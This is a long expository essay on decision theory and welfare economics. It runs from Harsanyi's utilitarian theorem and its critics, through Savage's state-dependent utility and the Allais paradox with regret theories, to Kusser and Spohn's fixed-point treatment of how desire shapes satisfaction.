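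The proof is short when there are two people, Ann and Bob, whose outcomes can combine in any way. Put each person's utility on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and write V(a, s) for the overall value of an outcome that gives Ann a utility of a and Bob a utility of s. Let V(0, 0) be 0. Now compare two gambles:

- a 50-50 chance that both do fairly well, with utilities a and s, or that both get their worst outcome;
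- a 50-50 chance that Ann gets a and Bob his worst outcome, or that Bob gets s and Ann her worst outcome.

Ann has the same half chance of a in both gambles, and Bob has the same half chance of s, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and must be equally good overall. Therefore

½V(a, s) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, s),

and V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s). The next step uses the way we measured Ann's utility. An outcome with utility a is as good for her as a chance a of her best outcome, otherwise her worst. If Bob has his worst outcome either way, V(a, 0) must equal a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, so

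V(a, s) = w × a + v × s,

where w = V(1, 0) and v = V(0, 1) are fixed weights. Overall value is a weighted sum of what Ann and Bob each have.

This argument depends mostly on comparing the two gambles, and that comparison is open to objection. Ann and Bob always have the same luck under the first gamble, but under the second, exactly one of them always gets the worst outcome. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first gamble, even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to.

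### Do the utilities measure what is good for a person?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if the proof is correct. Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers measured from gambles, rather than the happiness Bentham wanted to add up. Sen agreed that overall value would be a sum of these numbers, which he called V-values, but saw "no obligation to talk about V-values only" when discussing welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), Weymark describes the theorems as results about "weighted utilitarian" rules.

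Suppose Ann and Bob each have 5 units of happiness in one society, while in another Ann has 10 and Bob has none. Both societies contain 10 units, so Bentham would be indifferent between them. But if both people are cautious about happiness in the way the square-root curve describes, their utilities add up to 1.41 in the equal society and 1 in the unequal one, so the equal society ranks higher on Harsanyi's sum. The resulting view is prioritarianism, on which a gain in well-being counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

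Harsanyi replied that if Sen would base every social decision on the sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare was an elaborate "camouflage operation". In his 1987 chapter *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, he also stressed that the theory disregards any enjoyment or dislike of gambling itself, and said that people had often misinterpreted its utility functions. This helps his case somewhat, because a person's caution must then come from how much the outcomes matter, not from a dislike of gambling. It doesn't rule out the cautious column in the table, because the person in that column may be indifferent to gambling itself and still refuse to stake a moderately happy life on an even chance of a very happy one.

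The missing premise is what the philosopher John Broome called Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as great. If the hypothesis is true, utility and well-being can differ only in where zero is set and how large a unit is, and Harsanyi's sum is a sum of well-being. Broome recognized that the hypothesis seems implausible at first, because it implies, as Bentham's method does, that a sure 5 units of well-being is no better than an even chance of 10 units or nothing.

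Broome suggested that we could accept the hypothesis as a definition. Perhaps people can say which of two lives is better but have no settled idea of how much better, and gambles can then supply the amounts. Greaves develops this into a defence of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not pick out one quantity among several candidates. Similarly, whether one box is "twice the size" of another has no right answer until somebody decides whether size means height or volume. On her view, Harsanyi chose one way to make "well-being" precise, so Sen cannot accuse him of measuring it wrongly.

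This is a good defence for "well-being", which means how well a life is going and may have no precise scale of its own, but it works less well for happiness. A person who never gambles is still happier on some days than on others, and it at least makes sense to ask whether they were much happier on Tuesday than on Monday or only slightly happier. People may have no consistent answers, but if they do, those answers could conflict with the scale from gambles, and defining happiness by gambles would hide the conflict.

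*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) works out what such a conflict would mean for Harsanyi by combining his theorem with a similar one that starts from people's rankings of improvements. If the assumptions of both theorems hold, the two scales coincide. Anyone who thinks they differ must give up the assumption of Harsanyi's that prevents society from being more averse to risk than its members. Experiments can at least test whether people accept that assumption.

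### Why the sum needs a comparison between people

Even if gambles measured each person's well-being perfectly, we still would not know how to add Ann's to Bob's. Suppose a policy would raise Ann's utility by 0.5 and lower Bob's by 0.4, and we give both scales equal weight. The policy raises the total by 0.1. If we now measure Bob from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, he loses 0.8 and the policy lowers the total by 0.3, although his preferences have not changed. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that some weights w and v exist, but it does not determine their values. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scales have some further meaning.

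Harsanyi thought that an impartial person has to act as if these comparisons were possible, much as a rational gambler has to act as if every event had a probability. He may be right, but this doesn't tell the impartial person which comparisons are correct. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that equal weights follow from one more principle: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of well-being, they are equally good. But to apply this principle, we must already be able to tell when Ann and Bob have the same level of well-being.

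One way to compare people's utilities using only their choices is to count everyone's best outcome as 1 and everyone's worst as 0. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, imagines two people who each have the option they would choose above all others, though one is depressed and the other is quite happy. The zero-one rule counts them as equally well off because it uses only their choices. It avoids Robbins's objection by treating their feelings as irrelevant, which makes it poorly suited to adding up happiness.

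### Gambling on life satisfaction

Researchers can ask people to gamble on their satisfaction with life without first solving these problems. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) did so in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, with 300 people in the United Kingdom, recruited online to match the population in age, sex and party support. Participants read descriptions of five lives, A to E, covering work, relationships and physical fitness. In life A, someone loves a well-paid job and is surrounded by family and friends. In life E, someone is too ill to work and always lonely. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how satisfied each person would be, and the median ratings for A to E were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

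Cooper and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two conditions. Some gambled on the described lives and rated them afterwards, so the prize was a life rather than a satisfaction score. Others rated the lives first and then gambled on their own ratings. The results did not differ systematically between the conditions, which is some evidence that people can treat a satisfaction score as a prize in much the same way as a life they can picture.

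The personal gambles were imaginary medical decisions. For example, a participant could keep life C for certain or accept a treatment that would lead to life B if it worked and life D if it failed. The risk of failure started at one in two. Each time the participant refused, it fell, first to one in five, then one in ten, one in a hundred, and eventually one in a million. Cooper and colleagues placed the point of indifference between the last risk that the participant refused and the first that they accepted, and used it to calculate utilities with the formula that opened this section. Participants also made similar choices in the role of policymakers, between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that left some people better off and others worse off. They knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

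For each step between neighbouring lives, the median participant treated the fall as 2.2 times as important as the rise. Someone with this weighting would refuse a gamble with a one-in-two risk of failure but accept one with a one-in-five risk. If one person gave this answer at every step, the improvement from a rating of 2 to 4 would account for more than half of the utility between 2 and 10, and the improvement from 8 to 10 for about a twentieth. When gambles involving death were excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk. More participants, 87%, were averse to inequality between people, and this aversion had no significant correlation with political views.

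Cooper and colleagues applied the participants' curves to official British data, in which satisfaction averages 7.45, and calculated the uniform level of satisfaction that would be as good as the actual spread. It was 6.8 to 7.0 with the curves for personal risk and 5.7 to 6.5 with the curves for inequality, which is 0.5 to 1.8 points below the average. These figures depend on how people understand very small chances. If people treat a one-in-a-million risk as much larger than it is, they will seem more cautious than they are. A standard correction for this reduced the gap to between 0.3 and 0.7 points, but nobody has tested the correction at such low probabilities.

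The experiment shows that the theory can be applied, at least roughly, to a subjective good. Most people could answer the questions, though about one in six did not complete every gamble, and some of them were uncomfortable with choices about death. The model of personal choices fitted well for 53% of participants. The lives were imaginary, so the results show only what people say they would do.

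The curves are harder to interpret because they relate utility to the ratings people gave, and a rating is not the same as the satisfaction itself. If the felt difference between 2 and 4 is larger than that between 8 and 10, a person could be neutral to risks to satisfaction and still give the median answers. Cooper and colleagues point out that even an evenly spaced scale would leave the shape of the utility curve open, which is Sen's point again. Their method therefore separates caution from satisfaction only if the ratings are evenly spaced, which can't be tested with gambles. An earlier study by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues (2018) asked people to trade satisfaction against length of life, without gambling, and found a milder curve. Some of the extra bend in Cooper and colleagues' curve may come from attitudes to chance, although they suggest it may be because the earlier study didn't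 describe lives to anchor the ratings.

The results also challenge Harsanyi's argument. If everyone's well-being counts equally, his theorem implies that people should be exactly as averse to inequality as they are to personal risk. But 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. They may have made a mistake, or been cautious because they didn't know what other people would want. If neither is true, most of them reject the assumption Harsanyi uses to get from individual preferences over gambles to a sum of utilities.

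The gambles also offered each life as a fixed prize. A participant who chose the treatment and ended up in life D was supposed to be as satisfied as anyone else in life D, despite knowing that they had given up life C. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers outcomes but not the process that leads to them, and they suggest that later models should include people's expectations.

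## Feelings as part of the outcome (1953 to 1991)

A gamble on "life D" could be described more fully as a gamble on "life D, after turning down life C". The definition of an outcome allows this, since an outcome includes whatever the chooser cares about. But theorists who tried to include feelings in outcomes met two difficulties. First, Savage's version of the theory needs outcomes that could occur in any circumstances, and many feelings make sense only in some. Second, if theorists may add any feeling they like, they can make any pattern of choices look consistent.

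### States, acts and constant acts

*Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) explains Savage's theory with his example of a man finishing an omelette. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg beside it may be good or rotten. These are the two states of the world. The man can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Savage treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state.

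Savage inferred probabilities from preferences between bets. If someone would rather win a prize when it rains than when it stays dry, he concluded that they think rain is more likely. He then used the probabilities to measure utilities, which required a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that produces that outcome whatever the state of the world. Gaifman and Liu point out that he never listed this assumption among his postulates, and that it fails in his own example, because a constant act for "a six-egg omelette" would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even from five good eggs and a rotten one.

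Savage described outcomes as experiences rather than possessions, because the value of a possession can depend on the state. A bathing suit bought for a picnic is worth more if the picnic is at the beach. His experiences included a refreshing swim with friends, and sitting on a shadeless beach with a new tennis racquet while the friends swim. The value of these experiences varies less between states, but they are harder to attach to every state, since nobody can have a refreshing swim where there is no water. Possessions seem easier to attach, since someone who buys a bathing suit will own it wherever the picnic takes place.

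"Being cheerful" raises the same problem. Savage needed outcomes that can occur in every state and keep the same value in each. If being cheerful means only a mood, a man could perhaps be in that mood in every state, including one in which his wife has just died. But he may be horrified at the thought of being cheerful then, so the mood has no fixed value. If it means being cheerful because life is going well, its value is steadier, but it cannot occur in the state in which she dies. Small sums of money come close to meeting both conditions in everyday bets, but feelings tend to fail one or the other.

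### The man whose wife may die

The game theorist Robert Aumann put a case of this kind to Savage in 1971. His *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) appeared with Savage's reply in a collection of essays by the economist Jacques Drèze. Baccelli works the case out in detail in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015). Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets.

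Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to survive the operation as to die, and that he will enjoy everything half as much if she dies. Ten dollars if she lives is then worth as much to him as twenty dollars if she dies, because 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 × ½ × 20. A theorist who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to him will wrongly conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two in three, and Mrs Smith may agree to the operation because of that figure.

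Baccelli also considers other reactions. If nothing would matter to Mr Smith after her death, he will prefer one dollar if she lives to a million if she dies, and the theorist will conclude that he thinks her death impossible. If grief would make him more cautious, his apparent beliefs will depend on the size of the prize. Suppose money is worth its amount in dollars to him if she lives, and the square root of that amount if she dies. He can bet on her death, which has a 50% chance, or on her surviving and his also winning a one-in-five draw, which has a 10% chance. With a prize of $100 he chooses the second bet, since 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is only 5. With a prize of $9 he bets on her death, since 0.5 × √9 is 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 is only 0.9. This reversal breaks one of Savage's axioms, so the theorist will notice that something is wrong. But if grief halves the value of money or destroys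 it, Mr Smith's choices satisfy all the axioms, and the theorist can't detect the problem from them.

Savage replied that Aumann had left something out of the outcomes. Mr Smith wins either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and these can have different utilities. This description is sensible, but Savage's method requires a constant act for each outcome, so Mr Smith would have to rank an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in the state in which the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that the new description rules out saying that the value of the same thing depends on the state, although economists who study insurance commonly assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

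### What choices leave open

When the utility of the same outcome varies with the state, it is called state-dependent utility, and it prevents anyone from reading a person's beliefs off their choices. Suppose a person thinks that states 1 and 2 each have a probability of 0.5, and has the same utility function in both. An act whose outcome has a utility of a in state 1 and b in state 2 has an expected utility of

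0.5a + 0.5b.

Now suppose that another person thinks the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and that this person's utilities are 0.625 times as large in state 1 and 2.5 times as large in state 2. The expected utility of the same act is

0.8 × 0.625a + 0.2 × 2.5b = 0.5a + 0.5b.

Every act has the same expected utility for both people, so they make the same choices. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that any probabilities above zero can represent a person's choices if the utilities are adjusted to match, even when the person satisfies all of Savage's axioms. We could therefore attribute the same probabilities to all such people and explain every difference in their choices by their utilities.

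This matters to someone who acts on other people's behalf, but not to people choosing for themselves, who know what they believe. Suppose an adviser knows that the two states are equally likely and can arrange the same small improvement in either one. The adviser's choice of state makes no difference for the person who believes in even odds, but for the person who believes in 0.8 and 0.2, the improvement does four times as much good in state 2. The adviser can't tell from their choices which person is which.

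Within each state, choices still measure utility up to an arbitrary zero and unit, as gambles did for Ann and for Bob. But they do not determine how a unit of utility in one state compares with a unit in another. Comparing Mr Smith's utility as a husband with his utility as a widower is therefore as hard as comparing the utilities of two different people.

### Evidence beyond bets

The proposed repairs to Savage's theory all rely on more than ordinary bets. From 1961 onwards, Drèze studied cases in which people can influence the state. An archer who will win $100 by missing the target may miss on purpose, so bets on the shot are a poor guide to what the archer believes. But how hard the archer tries when the stakes change is evidence of how much the archer values hitting the target for its own sake. Baccelli objects that Mr Smith has no influence over the operation.

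Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead used preferences between imaginary lotteries. Mr Smith might have to compare two lotteries that each give her an even chance of living. In the first, he gets $50 if she lives and nothing if she dies. In the second, he gets nothing if she lives and $100 if she dies. He has to use the stated chances instead of his own opinion of them, so his answers show only what money is worth to him in each state. He would be indifferent between these two lotteries, so a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. His actual bets exchanged one dollar if she lives for two if she dies. The difference in value fully explains that rate, so he must think the two states equally likely. But nobody can run these lotteries, and his answers are about what he would choose with beliefs he may not hold. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go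 beyond choices.

The economist Peter Hammond thought that Savage's assumption makes no sense when people risk death or serious injury. In *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997), he gives each state its own set of possible outcomes, so nobody has to imagine enjoying a good dinner in a state in which they are dead. An outcome that can occur in several states has the same utility in all of them. To connect the states, however, Hammond assigns them hypothetical probabilities and even considers hypothetical choices between those probabilities, so his method also relies on choices that nobody can observe.

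Gaifman and Liu reduce the number of imaginary acts. For problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes, they need only two constant acts, one better than the other. Any act that ranks between them is exactly as good as some bet that gives the better outcome if a certain event occurs and the worse outcome if it does not. The probability of that event is the act's utility, just as a chance of tea measured the utility of coffee. The man with the omelette no longer needs a miracle, but he does need two outcomes that have the same value in every state. Two small sums of money may work for an omelette or a picnic, but they will not work for Mr Smith, and it is hard to think of any outcomes that would.

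### The Allais choices

The dispute about which feelings may count goes back to a lunch break in Paris in May 1952. Savage had come to a conference to present his axioms, and the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two imaginary choices. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2020), Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. With prizes of one million and five million, the choices are these:

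- one million for certain, or a mixed gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of one million, or a 10% chance of five million.

Savage took the sure million, and then the 10% chance of five million. Many people in later experiments have done the same.

No utilities for the three amounts of money can produce both answers. Suppose the utility of nothing is 0, of one million 1 and of five million 1.2. The sure million is then worth 1, and the mixed gamble is worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.01. The 11% chance of one million is worth 0.11, and the 10% chance of five million is worth 0.12. In both choices, the option that includes five million is worth 0.01 more. Other utilities would change this gap and might reverse it, but it would still be the same in both choices.

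The reason is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered balls decides the prizes, here in millions:

| Option | Balls 1 to 10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11% chance of one million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% chance of five million | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The two options in each choice pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and the two choices are identical on balls 1 to 11. Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom, the sure-thing principle, implies that people should ignore the balls on which their options pay the same, and anyone who does so will choose the same way both times. Savage came to accept this, changed his mind about the 10% chance of five million, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Dietrich and colleagues find his reasoning coherent but deny that it entitles anyone to identify and correct such errors in other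 people's choices.

Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, report his argument that a 1% chance of nothing feels very different depending on the rest of the gamble. In the mixed gamble it is the only chance of winning nothing, while in the gamble with a 10% chance of five million it is a small part of a 90% chance of nothing.

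Counting feelings as part of the outcome can make the two answers consistent. Suppose that winning nothing after giving up a sure million has a utility of −2 instead of 0. The mixed gamble is now worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, which is less than the sure million. The other two gambles involve no sure million, so they are still worth 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who takes the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second is now maximizing expected utility.

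With these utilities the penalty has to be greater than 1, the difference in utility between nothing and a million, so the regret would have to be worse than the loss of the money itself. If five million had a utility of 1.11, a penalty just above 0.1 would be enough. We cannot tell from the choices alone how strong the regret is, or whether the person feels any.

### Regret and disappointment

Baccelli and Mongin object that this explanation applies regret selectively. If one of balls 1 to 10 comes up, someone who took the sure million has missed five million and might regret it. If ball 11 comes up, someone who took the 10% chance of five million would have won a million by choosing differently.

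In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published theories that take account of regret in every case. In a simple version of such a theory, regret costs twice the square of the utility that the person missed. Getting nothing when the other option would have paid a million costs 2, as before. Getting one million instead of five costs 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, and getting nothing instead of five million costs 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. Subtracting the expected cost of regret from each option's expected utility gives these values:

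| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million or mixed gamble | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 11% or 10% chance, one draw for both | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| 11% or 10% chance, separate draws | −0.147 | −0.078 |

The sure million now beats the mixed gamble. But when one ball decides both of the other gambles, the 11% chance of one million also beats the gamble most people choose. Theories like Bell's compare the options ball by ball. This comparison is the same in both choices, so these theories satisfy the sure-thing principle and cannot produce the Allais pattern.

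Loomes and Sugden did produce it, by assuming that a separate draw decides each gamble. Someone who takes the 11% chance of one million may then win nothing while the other gamble pays five million, which happens with probability 0.89 × 0.10. This outcome causes the most painful regret in the example, and the wish to avoid it makes the 10% chance of five million more attractive.

The preferred gamble changes depending on whether there is one draw or two, even though each gamble's prizes and probabilities stay the same. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes that the dispute between Allais and Savage could be about transitivity and the principle that only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter, rather than about independence.

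Disappointment comes from comparing a prize with the other prizes the same gamble might have given. Bell, Loomes and Sugden developed theories of this feeling too. In one of Bell's rules, disappointment depends on how far a prize falls below the gamble's average. The average is 1.39 million for the mixed gamble and half a million for the 10% chance of five million, so winning nothing is more disappointing in the mixed gamble. If a shortfall of 1.39 million carries a penalty of 2 and shortfalls of half a million or less carry none, the figures are the same as with the original penalty, and the Allais pattern returns.

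This explanation violates the sure-thing principle, at least for sums of money. Changing the prize on balls 12 to 100 from one million to nothing lowers the gamble's average, which makes drawing ball 11 less disappointing. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a fully worked-out theory of regret or disappointment can preserve the principle or reproduce the Allais pattern, but not both.

A defender of the principle can reply that the outcomes include feelings as well as money. "Nothing, with great disappointment" and "nothing, with mild disappointment" are then different outcomes, so the two choices no longer match on ball 11 and the principle does not apply to them. But this reply runs into a version of the constant-act problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require preferences among all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that gives "nothing, with great disappointment" for certain,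 even though nobody can be disappointed by a result they were certain of.

Robin Pope raised a further objection about timing in 1985. People feel hope and fear before they know the result, while the theory assigns utility to results that have arrived. An outcome that includes both the hope of winning and the win covers the period before the person knows the result and the period after. Pope argued that the axioms exclude the earlier period and that including it leads to contradictions. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy later replied by making the feelings of each period part of the prize.

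### How finely to describe an outcome

Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. We could remove the circle by distinguishing "at home, having turned down Rome" from "at home, having turned down Oslo", and doing the same for the two cities. There would then be six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. The same method can make any choices consistent with the axioms. In 1968 Howard Raiffa complained that redescribing the Allais prizes this way meant that zero was no longer the same as zero. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that, without constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms". The theory would then rule out no behaviour, either as a description or as a standard. The economist Mark Machina later made the same objection.

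In 1990, Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as distinct if and only if the difference between them gives someone a rational reason to prefer one. Unless there is some reason to care which trip the traveller turned down, being at home is a single outcome and the circular preferences are irrational. Regret seems to provide such a reason, because an unpleasant feeling is worth avoiding even if the feeling itself is foolish.

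This makes the constraint rather weak for feelings. If turning down Rome really makes the traveller miserable at home, and turning down Oslo does not, the misery is a reason too, and it may be enough to remove the circle. Broome's rule can exclude feelings that a theorist has invented, but applying it requires finding out what the person actually feels.

The rule can also excuse people whose choices are irrational. Baccelli and Mongin discuss Amartya Sen's example of a guest choosing a slice of cake. The guest takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. These choices look inconsistent, but a polite guest who never takes the largest slice would make them too. Since it is rational to care about manners, Broome's rule allows us to treat "the medium slice" and "the medium slice when it is the largest"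 as different outcomes. But it allows this even if the guest has no manners and was just careless. The philosopher James Dreier objected that a preference someone could reasonably have had does not make their actual preferences rational.

Dreier suggested asking people whether they distinguish the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin think this can work for cake but doubt it would for the Allais choices. People may well say they would regret taking the mixed gamble, but this doesn't show that they regard getting nothing on ball 11 as a different outcome in that gamble than in the other. Regret could affect their choices in some other way.

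Broome's rule also requires a judgment about which preferences are rational before anyone can apply the axioms. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that standard decision theory already assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the person. The theory therefore provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. This is a fair account of the axioms, but it means they cannot settle whether the Allais answers are a mistake.

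Some relevant differences between outcomes are not feelings. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it equally. Many people would rather draw lots than simply give the kidney to either patient. If the only outcomes are that one patient gets it or the other does, expected utility theory cannot allow this preference, because the average of two utilities is never greater than both. People who prefer the draw care that the patient who dies had a chance to live. We could include that chance in the description of the outcome, and Broome's rule would surely permit it. Bradley and Stefánsson instead reject the usual argument for independence, that what never happens cannot affect the value of what does. They extend the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which does not assume independence, so that people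 can care directly about what could have happened.

A stricter limit would admit only differences that independent observers can agree on. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, requires such agreement about outcomes, though to define states of the world. Savage had distinguished "a five-egg omelette" from "a five-egg omelette and one good egg wasted" when the man throws the sixth egg away. Karni treats them as the same outcome because no one ever learns whether the egg was good. Applying this limit to the Allais choices would mean removing regret unless observers could agree on who feels it. The axioms would be testable again, but only because we had restricted outcomes to what people can observe.

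The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would prefer to keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. The regret formula above is one way to do this, if the outcome includes both the money and the regret. It fixes how much each missed prize hurts in every choice, so experiments could show that it is wrong. For example, it implies that the Allais pattern should appear when separate draws decide the two gambles and disappear when one draw decides both. A penalty invented for a single puzzling choice has no such implications. Baccelli and Mongin had called it "utterly unpractical" to develop models of regret in this way, and Schwarz concedes that they may be right. He adds that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule for combining utilities.

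## Happiness that depends on what one wants (1992)

With a fixed formula for regret, a theorist can predict how much regret a person will feel from the prizes the person won and missed. But many feelings also depend on how much the person wanted the prize, and in expected utility theory people are supposed to work out how much to want something by predicting how it will make them feel. Kusser and Spohn argue that this makes the theory circular. They present their argument as a modern version of an objection the English clergyman Joseph Butler made in the 1720s.

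### Butler's objection and the paradox of hedonism

Butler was attacking psychological hedonism, the view that people want their own pleasure and want everything else only as a means to it. He held that we find pleasure in things because we already have particular appetites for them, such as curiosity, ambition or compassion. Someone without appetites might still want to be happy, but this general wish, which Butler called self-love, would have "absolutely nothing at all to employ itself about". He made an exception for avoiding pain.

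The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that this argument concerns what people want, while hedonism is about why they want it. A person may need an appetite for chess to enjoy the game, but still have that appetite only because it leads to pleasure. Tilley (2018) discusses Sober's challenge and thinks Butler's argument at least blocks a popular inference to the conclusion that pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake.

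Butler's remarks are also an early source of the paradox of hedonism, the idea that people who pursue pleasure get less of it. John Stuart Mill came to believe this after a depression in his early twenties, and Henry Sidgwick later named the paradox. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* favours the simple explanation that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. It concludes that no version of the paradox is a convincing objection to the view that pleasure is what makes a person's life go well.

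*Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism* (Dietz 2018) gives an explanation closer to Butler's. Suppose nobody can be pleased without wanting something and believing that they have it or will get it. A person who wants only pleasure must then believe that pleasure is coming before they can have any. Holding this belief might make it true, but if rational belief requires evidence, a rational person will have trouble forming it. Better predictions would resolve the first kind of paradox, but even an ideal reasoner would face Dietz's.

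The problem that Kusser and Spohn describe would arise for an ideal reasoner too, and it doesn't require anyone to want only pleasure. In one of their examples, two men are watching Super Bowl XXII when the Broncos score the first touchdown. The man who wants the Broncos to win exults, and the man who wants the Redskins to win gets nervous. In another, a woman who became pregnant two years ago was miserable because she didn't want a baby. Now she is pregnant again and very happy because she wants one.

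A stronger desire for something does not always make it more enjoyable. People may pursue an aim so grimly that they cannot enjoy achieving it. Someone who has long gone without a thing they badly want may be frustrated by small amounts of it, or grateful for them. The argument requires only that the desire makes some difference to how much people enjoy what they get.

### Working backwards from results

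Kusser and Spohn distinguish a thing's intrinsic utility, the value it has for its own sake, from its extrinsic utility, the value it has because of what it may lead to. Driving can have both, since it is fun but may lead to a fatal accident. On the usual view, a thing's total utility is the sum of the two.

To find the total utility of an act, a person starts with the final results and works backwards. Suppose that a job has no value for its own sake but offers a 60% chance of satisfaction, which is worth 10. Going without satisfaction is worth 0. The job then has an extrinsic utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and its total utility is also 6. Suppose also that applying has an intrinsic utility of −1, and that half of all applicants get the job while the rest get nothing. Applying then has a total utility of −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.

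Let A be the job and B satisfaction, and write I, E and T for intrinsic, extrinsic and total utility. The calculation is

E(A) = T(B) × P(B | A) + T(not B) × P(not B | A)

T(A) = I(A) + E(A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. Each step uses only numbers that the person already has. In particular, the person must know how likely the job is to satisfy them before working out how much to want it.

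With money, this is usually possible, because the ice-cream vendor's desire for money affects the result only through the order the vendor places. Kusser and Spohn say that the act screens off the desire from its effects, meaning that, given the act, the strength of the desire does not change the probability of any result. Decision theorists may have overlooked this assumption because most applications of the theory start from results in the external world, where it holds.

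Desire can affect enjoyment in two ways. The woman's desire for a baby leads her to stop using contraception, which leads to a pregnancy, which makes her happy. Her act screens off this effect, as the vendor's order does. But her desire also shapes how she feels about being pregnant, without any further act. Two women could therefore do the same things, both become pregnant, and have very different chances of being happy about it. The football fans' desires affect their enjoyment only in this second way, since nothing they do on the sofa can help their teams.

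If desire affects satisfaction in this second way, P(B | A) is no longer enough. The person needs P(B | A and T(A) = x), the probability that the job will satisfy them if they want it with strength x. But x is the total utility of the job, which is what the person set out to calculate. Kusser and Spohn argue that someone who chooses a profession only by how satisfying it would be can't get started, because a profession has no definite power to satisfy a person until they have at least a rough idea of how much they want it.

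### Solving for the strength of desire

Although the person cannot calculate x directly, they can look for a value of x that the calculation returns unchanged, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Kusser and Spohn therefore replace the two formulas with one equation:

x = I(A) + T(B) × P(B | A and T(A) = x) + T(not B) × P(not B | A and T(A) = x).

If the person wants the job with strength x, the right-hand side is the utility the job should have for them. When the two sides differ, the desire does not match the satisfaction the person can expect.

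Suppose again that satisfaction is worth 10, its absence is worth 0, and the job has no intrinsic utility. The equation becomes x = 10 × P(B | A and T(A) = x). In the first case below, wanting the job makes it more satisfying. The chance of satisfaction is 0.2 if the strength of the person's desire for the job is below 5, and 0.8 if it is 5 or more. In the second case, strong desire spoils the enjoyment, so the chance is 0.8 below 5 and 0.2 from 5 upwards.

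| Strength of desire | Utility returned if desire helps | Utility returned if desire spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |

When desire helps, both 2 and 8 are solutions. A person who wants the job with strength 2 can expect a satisfaction of 2, and a person who wants it with strength 8 can expect 8. If the alternative is a job with a sure utility of 5, the first person should turn the new job down and the second should take it. Each is right about how satisfying the job would be for them. The theory doesn't determine what someone should choose if they have not yet formed a desire of either strength.

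Kusser and Spohn call it self-defeating for this person to treat the strength of their own desire as uncertain, because calculating what the job is worth removes that uncertainty. Suppose strengths of 2 and 8 are equally likely. The chance of satisfaction is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the job is worth 5. But the person now knows that they want the job with strength 5, which makes the chance of satisfaction 0.8 and the job worth 8.

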